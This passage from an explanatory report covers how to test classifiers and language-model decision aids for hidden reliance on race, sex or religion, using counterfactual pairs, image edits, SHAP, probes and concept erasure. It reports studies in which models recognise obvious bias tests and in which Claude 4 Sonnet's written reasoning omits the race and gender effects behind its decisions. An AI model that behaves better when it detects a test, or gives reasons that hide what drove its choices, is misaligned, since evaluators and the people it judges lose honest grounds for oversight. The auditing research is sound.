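Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models usually recognised an obvious test. When one application appeared under four names in the same request, the models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties aren't specific evidence about race. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. That fell to 2 percent when the applications also differed in quality. A decision support system built on a language model might behave better in an obvious test than in use, so its evaluator should hide the pairs among ordinary cases.

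### Edited images

Nobody can photograph the same person as a member of another sex or ethnic group, so a counterfactual test on images depends on editing software. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to alter the apparent sex of people in two sets of face photographs. They made 720 pairs from one set and 632 from the other, and asked five people to judge whether each edit had changed the right features and nothing else. Only 230 and 144 pairs passed, respectively. The generator also tended to remove makeup when it made a face look less feminine, but the team did not reject pairs for that reason alone.

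An ordinary classifier for blond hair then changed its answer in 10.26 percent of the pairs from the first set, and one for smiling changed its answer in 18.06 percent of the pairs from the second. A second group of five people judged that the edits had left hair colour and smiling unchanged in about 94 to 96 percent of cases, so most of the changed answers are probably real responses to the edit. Some, however, may be responses to the missing makeup rather than to sex. The results also apply only to the kinds of faces that the software edits well.

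An image generator asked to change one attribute may change others too, because it has learned which features usually occur together. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that removes makeup when asked for a male face but keeps the person's hair length. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that another method can change hair colour, gender and makeup in one edit. The problem is worse when the request is to change race, because the resulting images often accentuate stereotypes, as Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) found in *Physiognomy Revisited*. If an image generator asked to change a man's ethnicity also gives him a beard and shabby clothes, and the classifier then flags him, the evaluator cannot tell which change was responsible.

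One remedy is to edit less of the picture. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) alters only the face in a real photograph, then asks models questions such as which version of the person they would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. Another is to avoid generators. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) proposes adversarial images, which are original photographs changed slightly to mislead a model about the attribute. These images introduce fewer unwanted correlations, but they look less like a real member of the other group, so they are weaker evidence of how the classifier would treat one.

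Whatever the method, the evaluator needs control edits. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) examines classifiers that rely on the wrong part of an image. In that study, none of 2,174 accepted edits to one set of bird photographs altered the bird, but control edits changed the background in up to 23 percent of cases, according to detection software. If a targeting classifier changed its output as often after control edits as after edits to ethnicity, the test would provide no evidence that it relies on ethnicity.

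### What a clean result proves

Suppose an evaluator tests 3,000 random pairs and the output never changes. If the true rate of change is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent. The upper bound on the true rate, at 95 percent confidence, is therefore about 0.1 percent. If the army scores a million people, the output could still depend on the attribute for up to about 1,000 of them.

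The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs, so more pairs lower it. With 300,000 pairs and no changed outputs, it would be 10 people in a million. Running the classifier that many times is quick, but collecting 300,000 realistic cases may not be, and simulating whole conflicts is slower still. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three language models in three regions, partly to look for regional bias in the models' choice of targets. An even split would give ten runs for each model in each region. An event that never occurred in ten runs could still have a true rate as high as 26 percent.

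The bound applies only to the population the evaluator sampled. If a religious minority makes up 1 percent of the million, about 30 of the 3,000 pairs will concern its members. For this group alone, the upper bound is 9.5 percent, or 950 of 10,000 people, so nearly all the undetected cases could belong to it. The evaluator can reduce this bound to about 10 people by testing 3,000 pairs from the minority itself. Random pairs can also miss rare combinations of features, which an exhaustive search could find for some models.

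A clean result also does not cover anything that the evaluator held fixed. In the prepaid-phone example, changing only the label would never reveal the harm to migrant civilians, however many pairs the evaluator tested. Jung and colleagues observed a similar failure in practice. They trained a hair-colour classifier to give the same answer to both versions of an edited face, which cut the share of answers that changed from 10.26 to 2.53 percent. But the largest difference in error rates between the sexes grew from 47 to 51 percentage points. They attribute such failures to features like hair length, which correlates with sex but stayed the same in the edited images.

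### Whether race or religion can be switched

Some scholars object that an evaluator cannot change a person's race, sex or religion while keeping the rest of the person the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, takes her title from a television sketch in which Murphy wears white makeup to find out how New York treats a white man. She considers the sketch a brilliant illustration of the logic of paired tests, but she objects to a common theory of what they measure, which defines discrimination as the effect of changing a person's race and nothing else. She argues that this theory reduces race to its outward signs, such as skin colour or a name. If history and social relations create racial categories, changing someone's race also changes what their other traits mean to people. She adds that calling an act discriminatory both describes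 and condemns it, so measuring an effect of race cannot establish discrimination without an account of what race is and why the treatment is wrong.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) directs this objection at causal models, which assume that each causal link can change without disturbing the others (modularity). In the paper's example, attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what being Catholic is, rather than effects of it, so it makes little sense to isolate the effect of Catholicism while holding them fixed.

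The shopkeeper who attends a minority's prayers presents the same difficulty. If an evaluator changes his recorded religion but leaves his attendance in the data, the altered record describes a very unusual member of the majority. If the evaluator also changes his attendance, they have decided that it is part of his religion, which they cannot determine from a causal model.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that paired tests are meant to change a signal of race, not race itself. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés and found that those with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. The experiment tested whether employers treated similar applications differently when the name signalled another race, rather than whether an applicant would have got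 an interview after living a whole life as a white person. That seems a reasonable test of discrimination, whatever race is.

D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin had earlier proposed that such studies change the decision-maker's *perception* of race. Weinberger considers this too narrow, because one employer's perception cannot explain why earlier discrimination left an applicant with fewer qualifications. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call the perception view predominant in research on causal effects, and warn that studies based on it could establish or discredit discrimination claims in court.

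Other replies revise the causal model. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) treats race as a summary of more specific features, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. Changing someone's race then means changing the features that constitute it, which the researcher must specify. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids assuming modularity by using backtracking counterfactuals, which describe how earlier circumstances would have had to differ for the person to belong to another group.

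The objection does little to weaken a test that changes one column in a table, because the evaluator can change that column alone and the result is a fact about the software. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) therefore presents its results as evidence of influence within the model, not of causation in the world. The objection does more to weaken the finding that a migrant's chance of a flag falls from 80 to 20 percent, because that figure depends on treating the phone as something that goes with being a migrant. Mossé and colleagues accept that their framework makes such judgements explicit but does not remove the need for them.

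When an evaluator changes a person's religion to test a classifier, people may disagree about which other features should change with it. The evaluator can narrow this dispute by repeating the test with several lists of features and publishing each list with its result. Suppose the classifier flags a shopkeeper. If the flag disappears under every list, his lawyers can show that the classifier relied on his religion without arguing about which features are part of it. If the flag disappears only when the list includes prayer attendance, a court would have to decide whether prayer attendance counts as part of his religion.

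Courts can be strict about such definitions. Kohler-Hausmann describes a 2015 case in which the US Justice Department accused a North Carolina sheriff's office of discriminating against Latinos. The department's expert had sent two observers to count how many drivers broke traffic laws and how many of those drivers "looked" Hispanic. The judge excluded this evidence because the observers had no stated standard for who was Hispanic, and the department lost the case.

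## Feature attribution

Feature attribution takes one output, such as a score of 80, and assigns each input feature a share of it, whereas a counterfactual test starts from one attribute. To show that the classifier ignores religion, a developer might present a chart in which recorded religion has a share of zero.

### How the methods divide an output

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which adapts a formula from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The features are the team and the output is the earnings. In a model with *d* features, the share of feature *j* is

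> φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in *S*. In the usual version, v(S) is the average output when the features in *S* keep the person's values and the rest take values from randomly chosen people. The weights make the share equal to the average effect of adding feature *j*, over every possible order of adding the features.

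Suppose a classifier gives a score of 80 to anyone with both a prepaid phone and a new address, and 20 to everyone else. Half the population has a prepaid phone, a fifth has a new address, and the two are unrelated, so the average score is 26. For a person with both, fixing the phone first raises the average by 6 points, and fixing the address then adds 48. In the other order, the address adds 24 and the phone 30. The phone's share is the average of 6 and 30, which is 18, and the address's share is 36.

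Integrated Gradients, which comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), usually compares the input with a single baseline, such as an all-black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline *x′* to the input *x* and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

> IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here ∂f/∂xⱼ is the slope of the output with respect to feature *j*, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

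Both methods satisfy two axioms, although Integrated Gradients needs a reasonably smooth model to satisfy the first:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. In the SHAP example, 18 and 36 add up to the 54 points between 26 and 80.
- Linearity: if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its own function were the whole model. This is the definition that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use.

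The shares also depend on the people used for comparison. If the randomly chosen people in the example all had prepaid phones, the phone's share would fall from 18 to zero, even though the classifier would be the same. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that anyone who reports shares should state the assumptions behind them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the features was below 0.5.

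### Attributes that are not inputs

SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs, so an attribute that is not an input gets no share, even if some inputs are proxies for it. In the prepaid-phone example, migrant status is not an input. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the phone's share is 0.67 for every flagged person, migrant or resident, so a chart of these shares would not show that the false positive rate is higher among migrants.

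Including the attribute as an input does not solve the problem if the model gives it little weight. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which describes a tool for finding unfairness in neural networks, reports a test on US census data in which race had a SHAP importance of 0.010. Yet the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.564 (1 would mean equal rates). If race barely affects the output, most of that gap must come from other features that differ between the groups.

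*Conditional* SHAP can give a share to an attribute that the model never receives. The usual version, *marginal* SHAP, fills in missing features from anyone in the population, while conditional SHAP draws only on people who match the values already fixed. If an evaluator adds migrant status to the records, conditional SHAP gives it a share of 0.24 for a flagged migrant and reduces the phone's share to 0.44, because the chance of a flag is 80 percent among migrants and 33 percent overall.

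Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compared marginal and conditional SHAP on two networks that made the same income prediction for 98.5 percent of people. Marginal SHAP gave sex an attribution of zero in one of the networks, while conditional SHAP gave similar attributions for both. Frye and colleagues argue that conditional SHAP captures how a model depends on the information a feature carries.

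However, a conditional share is weak evidence of proxy use. The migrant's 0.24 is half the difference between the two flag rates, which the evaluator could have compared without SHAP. Conditional SHAP can also give a large share to a feature that has no effect on the output, because it correlates with one that does.

### Heat maps

For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels. Software can colour each pixel by its share of the model's output, which produces a heat map of where the model responds. The map does not show which attribute the model responds to there. If a camera system flags a bearded man and the map highlights the lower half of his face, the model may have responded to his beard, skin colour, age or expression, because the same pixels show all four. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to edit the image or study the network's internal representations.

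Integrated Gradients also assigns zero attribution to any pixel that has the same value as the baseline, because its formula multiplies by the difference between the two, (xⱼ − x′ⱼ). With an all-black baseline, the pixels of a pure black headscarf therefore get zero attribution, even if the headscarf caused the flag.

### A share of zero that hides an effect

A feature that *is* an input can also get a share of zero while strongly affecting the output. Suppose that *x* measures how often a man attends a place of worship, from 0 for never to 1 for daily, and that the output is

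> f(x) = 4x(1 − x)

The slope of this function is 4 − 8x. For a man who attends daily, with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives attendance a share of

> (1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ (4 − 8α) dα = 4 − 4 = 0

The output rises over the first half of the path and falls by the same amount over the second, so the effects cancel and attendance gets a share of zero. But if he attended half as often, moving *x* to 0.5, the output would rise from 0 to its maximum of 1. Attendance would also get a share of zero if the model ignored worship, so an evaluator who saw only the share could not tell the two models apart. SHAP with the same single baseline has the same problem.

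### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such cases also arise with ordinary curves. They consider a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature varies within a distance δ of a person's value and the other features stay fixed. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output stays constant throughout this neighbourhood and that it changes. The user sees the attribution and chooses between the hypotheses using any rule.

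The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can take values beyond the neighbourhood, and the baseline includes some of those values.
2. The possible models include ones that follow either hypothesis inside the neighbourhood and consist of straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

For any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, and for any rule, the theorem then states that

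> specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance that the rule accepts the first hypothesis when that hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the chance that it detects the second when the second is true. Both are calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin instead of using the attribution would give 50 percent on each, and no rule based on the attribution can bring their sum above 100 percent.

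The proof constructs two models that the user cannot tell apart:

1. Take a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, and let the function for the feature in question follow the first hypothesis near the person's value.
2. By linearity, the feature's share depends only on its own function. By completeness, that share is the function's value for this person minus its average over the baseline.
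3. Change the function's slope outside the neighbourhood. This changes the average, and so the share, without affecting anything near the person. The right slope can produce any share at all.
4. Build another model in the same way for the second hypothesis, and give the feature the same share.

The two models now behave differently in exactly the respect the user is asking about, but the feature has the same share in both.

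The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in a rich class, but attribution may still be accurate for some trained networks. The theorem applies only to features with more than a few possible values. This excludes a yes-or-no column for religion but includes likely proxies, such as location or the number of calls at certain hours.

Bilodeau and colleagues also examined how often attribution fails on average. For random curves of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, which are much simpler than a neural network, the attribution with a suitable baseline had the opposite sign to the curve's slope in more than a quarter of cases.

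### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether networks trained on real data avoid the problem, using five datasets of records and three of images. The records covered the origin of wines, credit approvals, chess outcomes, proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone. The images showed handwritten digits, clothing, and everyday objects and animals. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test cases.

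They then tried to tell from the attributions whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the correct answers by varying each feature by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and rerunning the network.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Simpler methods based on how the model behaves near the case, such as its slope, sometimes did much better on records. On images, every method was comparable to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on records may have been simpler, which would make a local slope a better guide. These results cast doubt on heat maps in particular, although the experiments tested single pixels rather than whole regions such as a face.

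Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a plainer method, which is to define the question precisely and query the model repeatedly. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate *L*, the chance of detecting a change of at least ε within a distance δ after *n* random queries is

> 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, a 5 percent change in the feature and a 1 percent change in the output, this formula gives a 92 percent chance of detection after five queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 percent takes about 20,000 queries, which is still practical for most software.

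### When a share does carry information

More recent work has identified when an attribution supports a reliable conclusion. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of a person's prediction informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other cases that the prediction alone would allow. They proved that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite number of other people in tiny regions and assign them any scores without changing the SHAP values for the person whose prediction is being explained.

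SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree's depth is limited. A tree of depth 10 can produce at most 1,024 different outputs, so it cannot fit every possible pattern. A developer who wants a reviewer to rely on SHAP therefore has a reason to use a simple model and disclose how simple it is. If the depth is unlimited, collecting more explanations does not help. But Günther and colleagues consider only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could support conclusions that are only probable, which would often be enough for an evaluator.

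The most encouraging result is a proof in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) that a model ignores a feature if the feature's SHAP share is zero for every realistic case and every artificial case that combines values from different people. Checking only realistic cases is not enough, and the paper gives an example in which the share is zero for all of them even though the output depends on the feature. An evaluator can create the artificial cases by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP.

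Shares are rarely exactly zero. For outputs between 0 and 1, Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that if the average size of a feature's share in the shuffled data is at most ε, some model without that feature has a mean squared difference from the original of at most *d*²ε, where *d* is the number of features. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.01, the average size must be no more than 0.0001 in a model with 10 features, but about one ten-millionth in a model with 300. The guarantee also covers only direct dependence, and an evaluator can test that more simply by changing the feature's column.

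Retraining the same kind of model can reverse the importance ranking of two features that are strongly correlated and equally important, as Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They conclude that auditing a single model for proxy discrimination can be no more reliable than a coin flip, and recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models.

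Two training runs may produce models that rely on different features, so audits of the two models can disagree and both be correct. For a classifier already in use, attributions averaged over 25 models could hide a proxy that the deployed model uses heavily, because the average describes the training procedure. Since attributions can change between training runs, there is good reason to repeat an audit after every retraining.

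### Choosing what to test

Günther and colleagues accept feature attribution as a heuristic for exploring data and finding faults in software, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. Attribution is also exact for some simple models. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, SHAP gives each feature the value of its function for a given person minus the function's average value. With a linear model, an evaluator can work out from this how any change in the feature would affect the score.

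An evaluator who knows which group each person belongs to can also use attribution to look for proxies. Because of completeness, the difference between two groups' average scores equals the sum of the differences in each feature's average share. Suppose a minority scores 12 points higher than everyone else on average, and that home district accounts for 9 of those points, phone changes for 2 and all other features for 1. The evaluator then has a reason to test home district first, by changing it in real cases and running the classifier again. The figures alone do not prove that home district is an unlawful proxy, or that changing it would lower anyone's score by 9 points.

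A developer can make a model's explanations misleading, so an evaluator who does not trust the developer should not drop a feature from the tests just because the share attributed to it is small.

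## Finding an attribute inside a trained network

A neural network can infer a protected attribute that nobody recorded, such as a person's ethnicity from a photograph, and use it to compute a score. Feature attribution does not show this because it divides the score among the inputs. An evaluator with access to the full model can look for the attribute in the model's intermediate calculations, then alter it there and see whether the score changes.

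### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network processes a case in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers, called activations. In DenseNet-121, a common network for medical images, the second-to-last layer has 1,024 activations. The final layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to produce the output.

Developers do not choose what each activation stands for. To find out whether a layer contains information about religion, an evaluator can train a probe:

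1. Run the network on people whose religion the evaluator knows, and save the activations from one layer.
2. Train a small model, the probe, to predict religion from those activations, without changing the network.
3. Test the probe on other people.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The weights define a direction, and people whose activations lie further along it score higher. Researchers usually report a probe's success as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random member of the group scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

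If a probe succeeds, the layer *encodes* the attribute, but the rest of the network may not *use* it. Suppose a layer has two activations, which are 5 and 3 for members of a religious minority and 4 and 4 for everyone else. A probe that subtracts the second from the first gets 2 for members and 0 for others, so it separates the two groups perfectly. If the next layer adds the two activations, it gets 8 for everyone, and religion has no effect on the output. If the next layer instead doubles the first activation before adding the second, it gets 13 for members and 12 for others, so religion can affect the output.

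### Race in medical images

Neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, although radiologists had widely assumed that nobody could tell race from an x-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks on three chest x-ray collections covering more than 200,000 patients, as well as on CT scans, mammograms, and x-rays of hands and necks. Networks trained on one chest x-ray collection and tested on another had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98. For mammograms the AUC was 0.81.

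Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were relying on. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses with at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. The networks also predicted race from filtered images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as x-rays. They could not isolate any feature responsible, and the team concluded that removing racial information from medical images might be impossible.

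The result does not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but race much less accurately. Its experiments suggest that the networks predicted race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. An evaluator of a targeting classifier that works on drone footage would have to test whether a network can predict ethnicity from that footage, because an analyst's inability to see ethnicity there does not show that a network can't detect it.

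Training a network to predict race from medical images can show only that the images reveal race. Gichoya and colleagues made the stronger claim that diagnostic models "appear to make use of this capability", although their experiments established no new disparities. Part of their evidence was that a probe could predict race from the internal features of a network trained to detect disease.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed how little such a probe proves. They trained the same kind of probe on four networks, with these AUCs on one of the chest x-ray collections:

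| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never processed an x-ray, so it could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. The probe still predicted race from that network's activations about as well as from those of the diagnostic networks. Similarly, in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, probes of three networks that estimate breast density predicted race with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83, whether or not the networks' training data had varied by race. An evaluator should also run every probe on an untrained network,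 since any success there comes from the data and the probe.

### From encoding to use

Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their diagnostic networks used race, but said their methods could miss weak effects. In one dataset, the networks were still worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients after the researchers corrected for differences in age and how common the disease was.

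A more direct test is to vary how strongly networks encode an attribute and measure what else changes. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues did this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). They added a second output that predicted the attribute, and adjusted the training so that this output strengthened or weakened the encoding. For each task they trained 125 versions of a network. Among the networks that detect an enlarged heart, those that encoded race more strongly tended to have larger differences in error rates between Black and white patients. The rank correlation was 0.47, on a scale from −1 to 1.

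Their dermatology network encoded age strongly and was less likely to detect acne in older patients, but varying the strength of the encoding had no clear effect on that unfairness. An evaluator who had found both might have wrongly concluded that the encoding caused the unfairness.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on one chest x-ray collection. In the combinations of task and attribute for which they report figures, networks that encoded the attribute more strongly had larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82. The networks also differed in their training settings, which could have affected both the encoding and the gaps, so this is weaker evidence that the networks use the attribute than an experiment that deliberately varies the encoding would provide.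 Together, the two studies make it likely that some diagnostic networks use race or other demographic attributes.

Both methods compare many networks, whereas a state that reviews a targeting classifier has one finished network to judge.

### Altering the attribute inside one network

An evaluator can test one finished network by intervening on its activations:

1. Find a direction for the attribute, for example by subtracting the average activations of non-members from those of members.
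2. Run the network on a new case and stop at the chosen layer.
3. Move the activations along the direction to a neutral point, such as the midpoint between the two groups.
4. Let the rest of the network finish the calculation, and compare the output with the original.
5. Repeat the test with random directions, to measure how much any disturbance of this size changes the output.

If **v** is the list of activations, **u** the direction scaled to length 1, and *b* the position of the midpoint along it, the third step is

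> **v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − b) **u**

In the example with two activations, this changes the activations from 5 and 3 in one group, and 4 and 4 in the other, to 4.5 and 3.5 in both. The layer that adds the two activations still outputs 8 for everyone. The layer that doubles the first before adding the second now outputs 12.5 for everyone, so the one-point difference between the groups disappears.

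The evaluator can also *steer* the network by pushing a person's activations along the direction towards one group. If pushing activations towards the minority group raises people's scores, the direction affects the output. But a large push can produce activations that no real person's data would, and the network's response to those may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour.

The random directions in the last step matter because almost any damage to a network changes its output. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from several language models. One model's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model did rely on parts of speech. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, apparently because it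 also destroyed other useful information. An evaluator who used only that method would have overestimated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

Later layers can also recompute the attribute from other activations. Belrose and colleagues therefore erased it at every layer in turn, recalculating the direction each time from activations already edited in the earlier layers.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

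The method that Belrose and colleagues introduced, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), comes with a proof. They showed that no linear probe can do better than giving everyone the same prediction if, and only if, the average activations are the same in every group. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by the mean squared difference:

> r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

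Here *x* is the list of activations and μ is its average over everyone. *W* rescales the activations so they are uncorrelated and vary equally, *P* keeps only the part that varies with the attribute, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from *x* removes that part.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Erasing gender from its activations lowered its accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The typical gap between women and men in how often it predicted the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations. A developer who erases an attribute and then retrains should therefore repeat the tests.

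The LEACE proof covers only linear probes and the data used to calculate the erasure. Suppose one activation is 0 for everyone outside a minority, −1 for half of the minority and +1 for the other half. The average is 0 in both groups, so LEACE changes nothing, and a linear probe trained in the usual way gives everyone the same score. But a classifier that flags anyone above 0.5 would flag half of the minority and nobody else.

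Traces of this kind are common in practice. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four networks that process face photographs, and tried to recover attributes such as smiling. On the data used for the erasure, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the proof requires. On new photographs, a small nonlinear network had average AUCs of 0.86 to 0.90. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose.

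Erasure can also seem to work overall but fail among patients with the same diagnosis. A study by He and colleagues used chest x-rays in which 88 percent of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of other patients. After erasing the tube from the activations, they could detect it with an AUC of 0.80, lower than the 0.89 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the erasure seemed to have worked. But among patients with the same diagnosis, they could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.77. Another published technique for removing attributes from medical images made the tube easier to detect within each diagnosis than it had been before.

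He and colleagues proved that part of this problem is unavoidable. If the attribute and the diagnosis are associated, making the group averages equal across all patients leaves linear information about the attribute among patients with at least one of the diagnoses, unless it also removes the linear information about the diagnosis.

An armed group that recruits mainly from one minority creates the same association. A probe run on the whole population might then fail to find religion, even though the network still separates civilians by religion. The evaluator should therefore run the probe on known civilians separately, but an army seldom has a list of them.

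### Race and sex in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used an intervention of this kind on language models that screened job applicants. They took 111 real information technology résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked each model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt also included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings.

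With simple requests, the gaps in interview rates were small. When Karvonen and Marks added details such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and white applicants rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, commercial models from 2024 and 2025, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. A targeting classifier that passes a test on short, simple cases could fail in the same way when it receives full intelligence files.

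Karvonen and Marks calculated directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented scenarios. In the four models whose internals they could access, they moved the activations to the midpoint along those directions at every layer and every word. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Setting the activations along those directions to zero instead left some models unable to give valid answers.

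The intervention also worked when the résumé gave no name. Karvonen and Marks had added membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, and neutralising the race direction removed most of the gap. Because that direction came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, race is a likelier explanation for the gap than the colleges' prestige or region.

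This is good evidence that the models used an internal representation of race. But the result concerns average gaps, which can close even when changing a name still alters individual decisions.

Directions do not always transfer so well between tasks. Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier experiment in which Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan erased a set of race-related directions from two smaller models. The erasure reduced the bias by about half, but it worked poorly when the request was worded differently. An evaluator who finds a direction in training data therefore has to check that it still identifies the attribute in the cases the classifier will handle in the field.

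### Stated reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which seems to offer an easier way to check for bias. A decision support system could show this reasoning to the officer who reviews each flag. The officer might hope that the reasoning would mention a man's religion if the system had counted it against him.

Karvonen and Marks checked whether models mentioned race or gender in their written reasons when their decisions were biased. They searched the reasons for words about race and gender and had GPT-4o review them, and neither method found a mention. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, because earlier research had suggested that models trained to reason before answering may explain their decisions more faithfully. Claude offered interviews to Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 résumés changed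 with the applicant's apparent race or gender. None of its reasoning about those résumés mentioned either attribute.

Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, in which case there was no effect of race or gender to mention. But chance would not produce a gap of 10 points in one direction, so race or gender must have affected many of them. The models' written justifications contained neutral points about the applicants' qualifications. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable for hard problems that a model cannot solve without it. A model can judge a résumé without written reasoning, and may also be able to rate a person's file for suspicion without it.

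These results cover a few models and one kind of decision, so they do not establish how often newer models leave such influences out of their explanations. They do show that when an explanation omits an attribute, the omission is poor evidence that the attribute had no effect. An officer who reads that a man was flagged for "irregular travel" cannot tell whether someone of another religion with the same travel would also have been flagged. The evaluator can find out by changing the religion and running the case again.

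### When the search finds nothing

A developer may report that experts searched the network for a representation of religion and found none. The strength of this evidence that the network ignores religion depends on which representations the search could have detected.

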